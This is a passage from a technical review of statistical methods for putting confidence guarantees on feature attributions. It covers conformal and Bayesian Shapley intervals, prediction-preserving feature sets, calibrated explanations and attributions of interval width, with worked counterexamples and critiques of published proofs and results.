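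The real outcomes determine only the interval's centre, φ(f̂). The threshold τ depends only on the inputs, the prior and the training procedure, so the interval doesn't widen even if the real outcomes look nothing like the prior. The interval also can't reveal that the model has learned the wrong relation, because it always contains the trained model's own explanation. To find such disparities, *Statistics and explainability* (2024) recommends studying the data-generating process before the model.

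### The synthetic test

Marx and colleagues can check coverage only when they know the true model, so they used simulated data. The data have three features with mean 0 and variance 1. The first two have a correlation of 0.99, and the third is independent of both. The outcome is a linear function of the features plus noise with variance 1. They drew 100 sets of true coefficients from a standard normal prior and generated 100 examples from each. The target coverage was 95%.

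Chen, Janizek and colleagues give the marginal Shapley value for a linear model as βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. Marx and colleagues derive a more complicated formula in an appendix because they require the scores to add up to the prediction itself, not to its difference from the average prediction. The two formulas agree when the features average zero, as they do in this simulation.

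The table includes a naive method, which refits the model 100 times and reports the spread of the explanations. The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which the true coefficients no longer follow the prior that the method assumes.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Coverage, true mean (1, 1, 1) | Coverage, true variance halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive refitting | 0.507 | 0.25 | – | – |
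| Uniform convergence | 1.000 | 3.93 | – | – |
| Bayesian | 0.950 | 0.97 | 0.751 | 0.960 |
| Conformal | 0.960 | 1.05 | 0.987 | 0.980 |

Naive refitting fails badly. Marx and colleagues show why with an example in which the true coefficients are (1, 0, 0) and the refitted models consistently underestimate the first feature. They fitted the models by ridge regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero by adding a penalty of λ times the sum of their squares. They don't state λ, but a value of 1 would turn (1, 0, 0) into about (0.75, 0.25, 0) on average, giving a quarter of the credit to the wrong feature. The refits agree closely because they share this bias, so their spread doesn't measure it.

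The uniform-convergence intervals always contain the true model's explanation, but they are about four times as wide as the conformal ones. For linear regression, the tolerance ε includes the term 3√(log(1/δ) / 2n), where δ is the chance of failure. With δ = 0.05 and 100 examples, this term alone is 0.37, so models whose squared error exceeds the best by 0.73 stay in the set. The first two features are nearly identical here, so one could raise one coefficient by 6 and lower the other by 6 before the expected error grew that much, and only a limit on the size of the coefficients excludes such models.

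Both methods that use the prior reach the target with intervals of similar width. The average is over 300 checks, three for each true model, so the difference between 0.950 and 0.960 is three intervals.

### Testing the robustness

In the second experiment, when the prior has the wrong mean, Bayesian coverage falls to 75% while conformal coverage rises to nearly 99%, which seems to favour the conformal method. Marx and colleagues conclude that the conformal method becomes unnecessarily cautious when its assumptions fail. But they tested only one shift of the mean, and it raises both correlated coefficients together.

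With nearly identical features, the data determine the sum of the two coefficients well and their difference poorly. Ridge regression keeps a fraction nv/(nv + λ) of the true coefficients along a direction in which the inputs have variance v. When both coefficients move together, v is 1.99, so with n = 100 and λ = 1 ridge keeps 199/200 of the movement. When they move in opposite directions, v is 0.01 and it keeps 1/2. A shift to (1, 1, 1) therefore leaves almost no error in the estimates, and the test could hardly have harmed either method.

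The following calculation is not in the paper. The true coefficients are (3, −3, 0), and the input being explained has its first two features each 1 unit above average, so the true attributions are +3, −3 and 0. The penalty is again 1, the value that matches the assumed prior. This penalty also implies an average interval width of about 1.06 in the original experiment, close to the 1.05 reported.

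Both correlated coefficients lie along the poorly measured direction, so ridge halves them, and the estimated attributions average +1.5 and −1.5. The threshold comes from simulations that follow the prior, in which the gap between the true and refitted attributions has a variance of about 0.25 for each of the two features, half from shrinkage and half from noise. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.5, which puts the 95% threshold at about 1. The interval for the first feature runs from roughly 0.5 to 2.5 and excludes the true value of 3.

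Because of noise, the estimate varies across datasets with a standard deviation of about 0.36. The interval covers the true value only if the estimate exceeds 2, which is about 1.4 standard deviations above its average, so it misses in about nine datasets out of ten. The same is true for the second feature, but the third is unaffected.

This does not contradict the theorem. Under the assumed prior, a pair of coefficients as far from zero as (3, −3) occurs about once in 8,000 draws, and a 95% guarantee allows failures far more often than that. It is more worrying that coverage for the two correlated features falls to about 83% in a milder case, where the true coefficients vary around (1, −1, 0) and each correlated coefficient has shifted by the same amount as in the published test.

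The same arithmetic makes the Bayesian result puzzling. In this linear setting, the ridge estimate with a penalty of 1 is the posterior mean, and the posterior has the same spread as the simulated gaps. Both methods therefore return nearly the same interval for a signed attribution and fail in the same worlds. Exact Bayesian intervals should still cover about 95% when the mean is shifted to (1, 1, 1). Something other than the stated shift must have lowered their coverage to 75%, so the table is weak evidence that the conformal method is more robust.

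In a linear model, dropping the penalty removes the dependence on the prior. The error of the estimated coefficients then depends only on the inputs and the noise, so the simulated gaps have the right distribution whatever the true coefficients are. Coverage therefore holds for every true linear model, as long as the noise level is right. The threshold rises from 1 to about 1.39, which makes the intervals about 40% wider. This fix does not work for neural networks, because their errors generally depend on the function being learned.

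### A prior over neural-network weights

An economist may well have an opinion about the linear model's coefficients in advance. Freiesleben and colleagues use a similar example, in which a researcher predicts students' mathematics grades from their grades in Portuguese. Her linear model has a slope of 0.77, which measures how strongly the two grades go together. A neural network that uses all the available features cuts the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but its weights don't correspond to anything in the school. A large weight may raise a prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights, so no education researcher has a prior belief about it.

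*Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) treats the data-generating process as what a decision-maker would believe after unlimited reflection, and any practical model as an approximation to those beliefs. A prior over weights could then stand in for beliefs about the functions the network computes, such as how smooth they are or how many features matter. An analyst who takes this view can draw networks from the prior and check whether the outcomes they generate look plausible. If they don't, the 95% figure doesn't describe anyone's beliefs.

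Marx and colleagues chose their priors largely by convention. For eight tabular regression datasets, they trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 units and drew 100 models from a prior in which each weight is normal with mean zero and variance equal to one over the layer's dimension. This prior treats the input features as interchangeable. It assigns almost no probability to only two of twenty features affecting the outcome, which many scientists would think quite likely.

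On MPG, a dataset on the fuel economy of cars, displacement, horsepower and weight all have high importance with narrow intervals. On the wine and protein datasets, the intervals overlap too much to rank the features with confidence. The MPG result looks more useful, but its intervals may be in the wrong place. Heavy cars tend to have large, powerful engines, so these three features are correlated, and the ridge example produced narrow intervals in the wrong place when features were correlated. The true importances are unknown, so the experiment can't show whether that happened here.

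In their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Marx and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 10, 100 and 1,000 images and explained them with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks. Another difficulty is that one of their priors draws every weight from the same normal distribution. A network with random weights does not recognise digits, so its simulated labels have little to do with whether an image shows a 2 or a 7. The calibration then measures how well training recovers an arbitrary labelling, which may be much harder or much easier than recovering the real one.

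Their alternative prior centres on the weights of a network partly trained on held-out images. Networks drawn from it resemble real digit classifiers more closely, but they also resemble one another, so the prior leaves out classifiers that work differently. Marx and colleagues found that the uncertainty fell quickly with more data and became negligible at 10,000 images. They suggest that networks trained on MNIST may converge to similar explanations, but that the result may also reflect the choice of prior. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the true attribution for each pixel is unknown, so they could measure the width of the intervals but not their coverage.

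### Confidence intervals without a prior

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) also addresses the true relation, using classical statistics. It constructs confidence intervals for a feature's average absolute Shapley value, computed from the true expected outcome given the features. The method requires neither a prior nor a simple class of models.

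The obvious estimate is the average of a trained model's absolute Shapley values. The model's errors carry over into this average, and an ordinary confidence interval does not account for them. The interval would be valid only if the model's error shrank faster than 1/√n, which Whitehouse and colleagues call unattainable. They add two correction terms, one for errors in the estimated Shapley values and one that uses the differences between the observed outcomes and the model's predictions. The main effects of the errors then cancel, leaving terms that depend on squares and products of errors. An error that shrinks somewhat faster than n^(−1/4) is roughly enough. With 10,000 examples, that means an error on the order of 0.1 instead of 0.01. Because the absolute value has a kink at zero, they also replace it with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows.

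These intervals have guaranteed 95% coverage only in the limit of large samples, whereas the theorems of Marx and colleagues hold for any sample size. The intervals also describe a feature's importance across the population, which suits the economist, but an individual applicant can learn nothing from them about a score of +26. Whitehouse and colleagues mention an earlier method for the Shapley value at a single input, but it converges more slowly and requires the values to vary smoothly with the input.

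Strong correlation is a problem here too. The corrections involve how common a combination of feature values would be if the features were independent, divided by how common it actually is, and the theory requires that this ratio is rarely extreme. For two normally distributed features, the stated condition holds only if their correlation is between −0.5 and 0.5. The simulation by Marx and colleagues uses a correlation of 0.99, far outside this range.

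## Covering a set of features that preserves the prediction

Nobody knows the true model outside a simulation, or can compute exact Shapley values for images. Alkhatib and Lowry therefore choose a target that anyone who can run the model can check. They return a set of features and require the model to predict the same class from those features alone.

Suppose the bank rejects applicants whose predicted risk exceeds 25%. The applicant in the running example has a risk of 46%, so the bank rejects them. If we keep the applicant's missed payments but replace their debt and job with the reference applicant's, the risk is 30% and the bank still rejects them. Missed payments alone are therefore a *sufficient set*. Debt alone is not, because keeping only debt gives a risk of 20% and the bank would approve the loan.

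Checking a set takes one model evaluation, however many features there are, and requires no reference explanation. The aim is a *fidelity* of, say, 95%, meaning the returned features reproduce the original prediction for 95% of new inputs.

### From attributions to a sufficient set

Nobody can test every group of pixels, so Alkhatib and Lowry test only the groups that an explainer's ranking suggests. They keep the features whose attribution is at least some threshold τ and set the rest to the baseline. Write S_τ(x) for the features of input x that survive the threshold. The score of x is

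σ(x) = the highest τ at which the model predicts the same class from S_τ(x) as from x,

where τ runs over the attributions of x or, to save computation, over their percentiles. Such a τ always exists, because the lowest attribution keeps every feature. For the rejected applicant the score is 26, since missed payments alone preserve the rejection.

A high score means that a few top features are enough to preserve the prediction. Failures occur at low scores, so the threshold q comes from the low end of the calibration scores. With n calibration scores and an error rate α, q is the k-th smallest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The explanation for a new input includes every feature whose attribution is at least q. With 99 past applicants and α = 0.05, q is the 5th smallest score. If that score is 9 points, the applicant's explanation consists of missed payments (+26) and debt (+13).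 The model's output for these two features is 52%, so the bank still rejects the applicant.

The rule as printed in Alkhatib and Lowry's paper uses the next score up, the 6th smallest of 99. A new score is at least that large with probability 94% instead of 95%. Their calibration sets contain between 936 and 3,188 images, so in their experiments the slip lowers this probability by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

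They propose four versions of the score. The *pixelwise* version treats each pixel as a feature, and it often returns scattered dots. The *superpixel* version divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels (about 50 patches in their code) and keeps a patch once enough of its pixels reach the threshold. The text describes "enough" as a proportion, but the code uses a pixel count, 100 by default.

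*Scaled values* also uses superpixels, but standardises each image's attributions to mean 0 and variance 1 because the same threshold applies to every image. Without this step, if two images had the same pattern of positive attributions but those of one were ten times as large, the threshold would keep more of that image only because of the difference in scale.

*Summed values* replaces the threshold with a running total. For each calibration image, it finds the smallest sum of absolute attributions at which the kept pixels preserve the class. For a new image, it keeps the top pixels up to the calibrated sum. The printed formula for new images adds signed attributions instead, which is probably a notation error. With attributions of 5, 3 and −4 and a limit of 6, the running totals are 5, 8 and 4, so the formula keeps the pixels with 5 and −4 but drops the one with 3.

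### The gap in the proof

Alkhatib and Lowry's theorem states that, with probability at most α, the returned set omits a feature important for preserving the class. In their proof, a feature is important if leaving it out changes the prediction. The proof begins with the usual rank argument, which shows that a new score falls below q with probability at most α. The printed version counts the calibration scores above the new one instead of those below, but this is easy to correct.

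The main problem is the proof's next step, which treats "the new score is at least q" as equivalent to "the returned set contains the important features". A score of at least q means that some threshold at or above q preserves the class. The returned set uses q itself, which may be lower than that threshold and so let in more features. The equivalence holds only if adding features to a set that preserves the prediction never changes the prediction.

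The following counterexample is not in their paper. A model has two classes and three features, and its prediction stays the same when the original class has a probability above 0.5. The table gives this probability for two photos, A and B.

| Features kept | Photo A | Photo B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1, 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
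| 2, 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |

The exact Shapley values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for photo A, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for photo B. Photo A keeps its class with feature 1 alone, loses it when feature 2 is added, and regains it when feature 3 is added. Its score is 0.6. Photo B needs all three features to keep its class, so its score is 0.2.

Now suppose that 90% of photos behave like A and 10% like B, and the user wants 95% fidelity. In a large calibration set, more than 5% of the scores equal 0.2, so q is 0.2. For every A photo, the method returns features 1 and 2, and keeping only those changes the model's prediction. Only the B photos keep their class, so fidelity is 10%. The theorem also fails as worded, because the set returned for photo A omits feature 3, and leaving that feature out changes the prediction.

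Even if the theorem were true, its wording would be too weak to guarantee that the set preserves the prediction. Suppose a model recognises a dog from either its head or its tail. Removing only one of them doesn't change the prediction, so neither is important by this definition. A set that contains neither would satisfy the theorem, but the model couldn't recognise the dog from it.

Such reversals also happen with real classifiers. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) shows a photo that a vision transformer still labels a goldfish when given only the quarter of the image with the highest SHAP scores. Adding a single patch changes the label to axolotl, a kind of salamander. In an example from *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), adding three features changes the label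 from sea turtle to coral reef.

### Restoring the guarantee

A stricter score closes the gap. This repair is also absent from Alkhatib and Lowry's paper. Define

σ*(x) = the highest τ such that the model predicts the original class from S_t(x) for every t ≤ τ,

and let q* be the k-th smallest of these scores in the calibration set. By the argument about ranks, a new input has σ*(x) ≥ q* with probability at least 1 − α. When it does, q* is one of the thresholds t that the definition covers, so the returned set preserves the class.

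The set changes only when the threshold passes an attribution value, so an image with 50 superpixels has at most 50 non-empty sets to test. The published code already evaluates up to 99 thresholds for each image, but it records only the highest one that succeeds and ignores any failures below it. Testing only percentiles may leave q* between two tested levels for a new image. Rounding q* down to the lower level, or using the whole image if there is no lower level, keeps the proof valid.

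The drawback is larger sets. The stricter score is never above the original one, so q* is never above q. In the example, photo A's score drops from 0.6 to 0.1, and q* becomes 0.1. Every photo's set then contains all three features, so the explanation is perfectly faithful but doesn't show which features matter.

The repair is a special case of a result by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). They extend conformal prediction from guaranteeing coverage to controlling the average of any bounded loss that never rises as the sets become more cautious. They prove that without this condition the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. To fix this, they replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. If the loss is 1 when the class changes and 0 otherwise, this gives exactly σ*. They warn that the fix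 is useful only when the loss rarely rises.

The user can also calibrate the failure rate directly by fixing a list of thresholds in advance, measuring how often each one changes the class on the calibration set, and picking the highest threshold with few enough failures. If a 15% failure rate is acceptable in the example, a threshold of 0.5 returns feature 1 alone and fails only for the B photos, while the stricter score would still return every feature.

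The difficulty is that a bad threshold may look good by luck, especially when the list is long. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, bound the resulting excess for m thresholds and n independent calibration examples. For a loss between 0 and 1 the bound is

√( log(2m) / (2n) ) + 1 / ( 2√( 2n log(2m) ) ).

With 100 thresholds, the bound is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.8 points for 10,000. To guarantee 95% fidelity, the user has to subtract the bound from the 5% of failures allowed, so 1,000 examples are too few. The largest calibration set in Alkhatib and Lowry's experiments has 3,188 images, which gives a bound of about 3.2 points. The chosen threshold can therefore change the class in at most about 1.8% of the calibration images.

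*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) relates the excess to how much a single example can change the chosen threshold. If the failure rate crosses the target once and steeply, adding one image barely moves the threshold. If the failure rate comes close to the target at two distant thresholds, adding one image can switch the choice from one to the other. A class that disappears and returns as features are added can produce the second case.

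Conformal methods for other structured outputs have a related requirement. In *Compact Conformal Subgraphs*, Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026) look for a small part of a road network that contains the route a driver will take. Suppose two routes have two road segments each and carry 30% of the traffic each, while a third has three segments and carries 40%. The smallest network that covers 60% of the traffic consists of the two short routes. The smallest that covers 70% consists of one short route and the long one, so raising the target removes a short route. Gollapudi and colleagues therefore use an approximate algorithm whose networks are nested, so a route inside one network is also inside every larger one.

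Alkhatib and Lowry's feature sets are already nested, since lowering the threshold only adds features. But nesting alone is not enough for their target, because adding pixels to a set that preserves the prediction can change the prediction. Adding roads to a network, by contrast, never removes a route it already contains.

### Results on six image datasets

Alkhatib and Lowry tested the original method on six datasets, using classifiers based on ResNet50, a convolutional neural network. They compared KernelSHAP and FastSHAP with the gradient methods GradientSHAP, Saliency and InputXGradient. The table shows results for scaled values at 95% confidence. "Kept" is the average share of the image in the returned set. The table omits the Cards dataset because several of its published fidelity figures seem to be FastSHAP results for other confidence levels, copied into the wrong columns.

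| Dataset | FastSHAP kept | FastSHAP fidelity | GradientSHAP kept | GradientSHAP fidelity | KernelSHAP kept | KernelSHAP fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals 10 | 27% | 0.941 | 59% | 0.946 | 94% | 0.948 |
| Dogs and Cats | 28% | 0.943 | 31% | 0.901 | 96% | 0.958 |
| Imagenette | 34% | 0.965 | 38% | 0.940 | 95% | 0.955 |
| Oxford Pets | 55% | 0.912 | 68% | 0.910 | 95% | 0.955 |
| Flowers 102 | 90% | 0.913 | 87% | 0.914 | 96% | 0.957 |

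FastSHAP gave the smallest sets on every dataset here except Flowers 102, where every explainer's sets covered at least 83% of the image. That dataset has 102 classes, so the model could predict many other classes when part of a flower is masked. The user can also get smaller sets by accepting lower fidelity. On Animals 10, FastSHAP kept 52% of the image at 99% confidence, with a fidelity of 0.980, and 15% at 85% confidence, with a fidelity of 0.854.

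On Animals 10, KernelSHAP returned the whole image about 94% of the time and an empty set otherwise, much like the procedure described earlier that ignores its input. This follows from the size of its sets, which cover 0.944 of the image on average, with a standard deviation of 0.23. For shares between 0 and 1 with this average, the largest possible standard deviation is √(0.944 × 0.056), or 0.23, and it occurs only if practically every set is either the whole image or empty. The same calculation gives the same result on the other datasets.

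The pixelwise results are worse. For GradientSHAP on Dogs and Cats, fidelity was 0.787, which is 16 percentage points below 0.95. If the true fidelity were 0.95, chance would shift the measured value by about half a point with 3,188 calibration images and 9,312 test images.

These failures show how often the gap in the proof matters. If the calibration and test images are exchangeable, only about 5% of test images should have a score below the threshold, but the class changed for 21% of test images. So for at least 16% of them, a smaller set preserved the class but the larger set the method returned did not, as happened with photo A. The stricter score would have caught these cases, though the published results don't show how much larger the sets would have become.

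Other pixelwise results also fall short. FastSHAP reached 0.848 on Imagenette at 95% confidence and 0.705 on Oxford Pets at 85%. Alkhatib and Lowry conclude that superpixels uphold the guarantee more reliably. But under a valid guarantee, a poor scoring function would only make the sets larger, not lower their coverage. Superpixels probably help because adding a coherent patch reverses the prediction less often than adding scattered pixels. Even with superpixels, 20 of the 25 combinations of explainer and dataset (excluding Cards) fell below 0.95 with scaled values. Some missed by too little to matter, but GradientSHAP's 0.901 on Dogs and Cats is about 11 standard errors below the target.

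### Checking the set directly

A user who has the model may not need a probability for this target, because they can check it directly. After computing the returned set for a new image, they can run the model on it and see whether the class is the same. If it isn't, they can lower the threshold until it is. This takes at most about 50 evaluations with superpixels, and it preserves the prediction for every image without calibration data or an assumption of exchangeability. The user can't take this shortcut when the target is the exact Shapley values or the true model's explanation.

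Calibration still saves time because a new explanation requires no search once the threshold is known. This could matter for a system that explains a stream of images in real time. Calibration also lets users compare explainers by the size of their sets at the same fidelity. Even in these cases, checking the returned set takes only one evaluation, and a user who skips the check accepts a 5% failure rate.

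### Masked images and the training data

Preserving the prediction may not mean much if the masked image is unlike anything in the training data, such as a photo with three-quarters of its area set to a baseline value. Alkhatib and Lowry use zero as the baseline, which after normalisation is roughly the average colour of the training images. They chose a fixed baseline over marginal or conditional replacements because it is simple and works with explainers that don't estimate Shapley values.

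The model has to assign some class even to a blank image, and images of that class then need hardly any features to keep their prediction. This seems to have happened on Dogs and Cats. With unscaled superpixels, KernelSHAP's sets covered 95.5% of the image on average, again with the largest possible spread, so about 420 of the 9,312 test images received practically empty sets. The reported fidelity was still 1, which means that an empty set was "sufficient" for all of these images, presumably because the model gives a blank image the same label. The flat areas may also cause the opposite error by changing the prediction even when the remaining pixels would preserve it against a natural background.

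Xue and colleagues defend masking images by arguing that vision transformers can remain accurate when they see only a fraction of the picture. This may not hold for a convolutional network such as ResNet50, and a model with high overall accuracy on masked images could still be biased towards one class.

A better reply is that the set is sufficient relative to a stated replacement for the excluded features, just as an exact Shapley value is exact relative to a stated reference applicant. The repaired proof works for any fixed replacement, so a user who distrusts flat colour can calibrate with a blurred copy of the image. But this reply supports a narrower claim than Alkhatib and Lowry's abstract, which says the set preserves the prediction "regardless of the information carried by the excluded features". They test only one replacement, and another could change the predicted class.

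### Information in the shape of the mask

A mask can also preserve the prediction through its shape, whatever the pixels inside it show. For example, an explainer with access to the predicted class could return a patch of grass on the left for every dog and on the right for every cat. If the classifier happens to predict "dog" from a bright patch on the left and "cat" from one on the right, fidelity is 100% and the sets are tiny, even though the grass has nothing to do with either animal.

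*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) analyses this leakage with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. For a class C, a mask M and a masked image x′,

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is the information the masked image gives about the class. The right side adds the contributions of the visible pixels and the mask's shape, then subtracts a correction for what the shape would add for someone who already has the masked image. If dogs and cats are equally common, the grass contributes 0 bits and the position of the patch contributes 1 bit. The flat background makes the mask visible in the masked image, so the correction is 0 and the whole bit comes from the shape. If similar grass filled the removed area, nobody could tell where the patch had been, so the correction would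 be 1 bit and the total would be 0.

The fill therefore affects leakage as well as realism. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) avoids flat areas by using two versions of each image, a clean one and one with a planted trigger that changes the model's prediction. The mask selects which pixels of the altered image to restore from the clean one. This works for a benchmark, but not for a bank's or hospital's model that has no planted trigger.

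Leakage is most dangerous when someone trains a model on masked images, because the model can then learn to predict the class from the mask's shape. Alkhatib and Lowry don't retrain the classifier, so it would have to respond to shapes already. This is possible with superpixels because they tend to follow the edges of objects, and a group of them can have the outline of a dog. One could test for it by laying the mask from a dog photo over a picture without animals. If the model still predicted "dog", the prediction would be coming from the outline. Alkhatib and Lowry don't report such a test.

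Leakage can also make a class look more likely than it is. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, show that this can happen with explainers that compute attributions for a chosen class, including SHAP. Suppose a model gives a photo a 55% probability of being a dog. An explainer that computes attributions for the dog class may keep only the parts of the photo that favour it, and the model may then give the masked photo 95%. The predicted class is the same, so the set counts as sufficient, but the reader can no longer see that the original probability was only 55%.

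Jethani and colleagues propose explainers that favour features which keep the whole distribution of predicted probabilities close to the original. The conformal target could similarly require every class probability to stay within, say, 10 points of its original value, instead of requiring only the same top class. The jump from 55% to 95% would then count as a failure. The calibration would still need the stricter score, because adding a feature can also move the probabilities away from their original values.

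## Leaving the guarantee on the prediction and explaining its uncertainty

A feature set can preserve a wrong prediction. If the bank's model overestimates the risk of people with missed payments, missed payments alone are still a sufficient set for the rejection. The last of the four targets avoids this problem by guaranteeing coverage of the outcome, which the bank eventually observes. The attribution then describes a calibrated prediction, or the uncertainty around it, and has no coverage guarantee of its own.

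In *Calibrated Explanations*, Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023) calibrate a model first and then explain the calibrated output. A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability of 90%, the event happens about 90% of the time. Many models are not calibrated, and Löfström and colleagues argue that explaining such a model means dividing up a probability that doesn't match how often the event happens, which will mislead anyone who uses the explanation to make a decision.

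This suits a loan officer who wants to know an applicant's real risk. It is less suitable for an applicant whom the bank rejected using the uncalibrated model, because the explanation describes a corrected version of that model.

### Feature weights from calibrated probabilities

For yes-or-no outcomes, Calibrated Explanations uses a Venn–Abers predictor, which sorts the calibration applicants by the model's score and fits a step function that never decreases. The height of each step is the share of defaults among the applicants on it. The fit also includes the new applicant, whose outcome is unknown, so the method fits the function twice, once as if they will repay and once as if they will default.

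Suppose the rejected applicant lands on a step with 11 past applicants, of whom 5 defaulted, and that adding one person doesn't change which applicants share the step. The two fits give p₀ = 5/12, or 42%, and p₁ = 6/12, or 50%. A formula combines them into one estimate:

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁) = 6/13, or 46%.

The guarantee applies to the probability computed with the applicant's actual outcome, though nobody knows in advance which of the two that is. Suppose that T of the 12 people on the step default, counting the new applicant. The 12 are exchangeable, so the new applicant is equally likely to be any of them and defaults with probability T/12. The method computes this same value when it uses the true outcome.

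But the range from 42% to 50% is not a confidence interval. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) states that the range must contain the true probability, which is too strong. Take a fixed group of 11 past applicants whose true default rate is 30%. The range computed from their outcomes contains 30% only if exactly 3 of the 11 defaulted, which happens about 26% of the time.

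To get a feature's weight, the method changes that feature's value, calibrates the prediction for each altered input, and subtracts the average from p. Suppose the only alternative value for missed payments is the reference applicant's. The altered applicant lands on a step with 12 past applicants, one of whom defaulted, so the bounds are 1/13 and 2/13, or 8% and 15%, and the estimate is 14%. The weight of missed payments is then 46 − 14 = +32 points. Subtracting each bound from 46 instead gives a range from +31 to +38.

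This range treats the original 46% as exact. Allowing for its bounds of 42% and 50% would widen the range to between +26 and +42. Neither range has guaranteed coverage, because the altered applicant was not drawn from the population and has no observable outcome.

Unlike Shapley values, the weights also need not add up to the difference in output between the applicant and the reference. If calibration leaves the other model outputs in the loan example unchanged, debt has a weight of +16 and the job has a weight of −6. The three weights then add up to 42 points, although the outputs differ by only 36. This happens because the method counts each joint effect in full for every feature involved. But each weight has a simple meaning, and the method attaches it to a condition such as "more than two missed payments". The method can also list the calibrated probability under other conditions.

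*Calibrated Explanations for Regression* extends the method to numerical outcomes. The calibrator adds the errors from the calibration set to the new prediction to produce a distribution of possible outcomes. The interval from its 5th to its 95th percentile covers the outcome with 90% probability. The software's documentation, Calibrated Explanations' *Conformal Interval Regression (CPS)*, disclaims any guarantee when the data drift and describes the ranges on the feature weights only as summaries of the model's behaviour under perturbation.

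The 2024 version saves time by altering the calibration set instead of the new input. It perturbs each feature once in advance and stores a separate calibrator for each. Across 25 datasets, Löfström and colleagues cut the average time per explanation from 0.22 seconds to 0.002, although the initial setup took 20 to 28 times as long. However, the weights no longer come with conditions, and in ordinary regression their relative sizes are the same for every input, so they explain little about an individual case.

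### Dividing the width of an interval

An attribution can also explain why a prediction is uncertain. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, define a Shapley game in which the value of a set of features is the width of a conformal interval. For each set A, they train a model on those features alone, calibrate it and compute the interval for the input. With the absolute error as the nonconformity score, the value is

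v(A) = 2q_A,

where q_A is the threshold for the model trained on A.

Suppose a courier predicts delivery times from distance and traffic. The 90% interval is 30 minutes wide with no features, 20 with distance, 26 with traffic and 12 with both. The Shapley values are

φ(distance) = ½ × (20 − 30) + ½ × (12 − 26) = −12,

φ(traffic) = ½ × (26 − 30) + ½ × (12 − 20) = −6.

The two values add up to −18, the difference between 12 and 30 minutes. Knowing the distance accounts for two-thirds of the reduction. A feature can also have a positive value, because a model trained with a useless extra feature may make larger errors.

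Il Idrissi and colleagues also compute *proportional* Shapley values, which divide a joint effect according to what each feature achieves alone. Distance alone narrows the interval by 10 minutes and traffic alone by 4, so the other 4 of the 18 minutes come from using them together. Dividing those 4 minutes in the ratio 10 to 4 gives totals of −12.9 for distance and −5.1 for traffic. The ratio must use each feature's reduction from the width with no features. If it used the raw widths of 20 and 26, traffic would receive more of the joint reduction because its interval is wider. Il Idrissi and colleagues suggest comparing the rankings from the ordinary and proportional values and looking more closely when they disagree.

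In this game, each of the four intervals covers the delivery time with at least 90% probability. The −12 and −6 have no coverage guarantee, and they would change with a different random split of the data. They also describe retrained models, not just the one the courier uses, so a feature that the courier's model ignores could still receive a large share.

The game also requires a lot of computation, because ten features require 1,024 trained models. Il Idrissi and colleagues reduce the number by sampling orders in which the features join, so 50 orders need at most 500 models. Using the absolute error as the score gives every delivery the same interval width and therefore the same attribution. Explaining one delivery requires a score that adapts to the input.

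For classification, *Explaining Set-Valued Predictions* (Johansson, Sönströd and Maalej, 2025) applies SHAP to the p-value of each class label. A label's p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k of the n calibration scores are at least as large as the label's own score. A 90% prediction set contains the labels whose p-values exceed 0.1. If "repay" has a p-value of 0.12 for an applicant, the attribution shows which features keep it in the set. The coverage guarantee again applies to the set of labels.

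### Dataset-level and instance-level uncertainty

The width of an interval depends on the calibration set as well as on the input. In the earlier example with 19 deliveries, the threshold was 8.4 minutes. If the delivery with the largest error had been off by 0.2 minutes instead of 12.7, the threshold would have been 7.0 minutes. Every future interval would then be 2.8 minutes narrower, even though nothing about the future deliveries had changed. An attribution of the full width therefore mixes the effect of the calibration set with the effects of the delivery's features.

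*A Tale of Two Uncertainties* (ICML 2026) divides the width of the prediction interval into a baseline that comes from calibration and a deviation specific to the input, then uses Shapley values to attribute both parts to the features. The parts add up exactly to the full width.

A simple version of such a split uses the intervals f(x) ± q·u(x) from the introduction to conformal prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is 1.5 and u averages 5 across the calibration deliveries, so the average width is 15 minutes. A delivery with u(x) = 8 has an interval 24 minutes wide, of which 15 are the baseline and 9 are specific to that delivery. The 9 minutes might consist of +7 for roadworks, +3 for distance and −1 for the time of day. The courier can avoid the roadworks, but reducing the 15 minutes would take a better model or different calibration data.

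The 90% coverage applies only to the whole 24-minute interval. An interval built from the 15-minute baseline alone would cover this delivery less often, and the remaining 9 minutes are not an interval.

Some of the baseline may come from calibration examples that have little in common with the input. The article *when calibration makes uncertainty look larger*, from the German research centre RC Trust, describes a test on used-car listings. For a fairly new car with low mileage, the researchers gradually gave less weight to old cars with high mileage in the calibration set. The interval shrank from about 4,855 to 4,545 US dollars. The difference of 310 dollars measures how much the old cars contributed to the width. Because the procedure keeps a reweighting only when it narrows the interval, the smaller interval no longer has the ordinary guarantee, and the buyer should still rely on the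 original one.

### Explanation sets that contain labels

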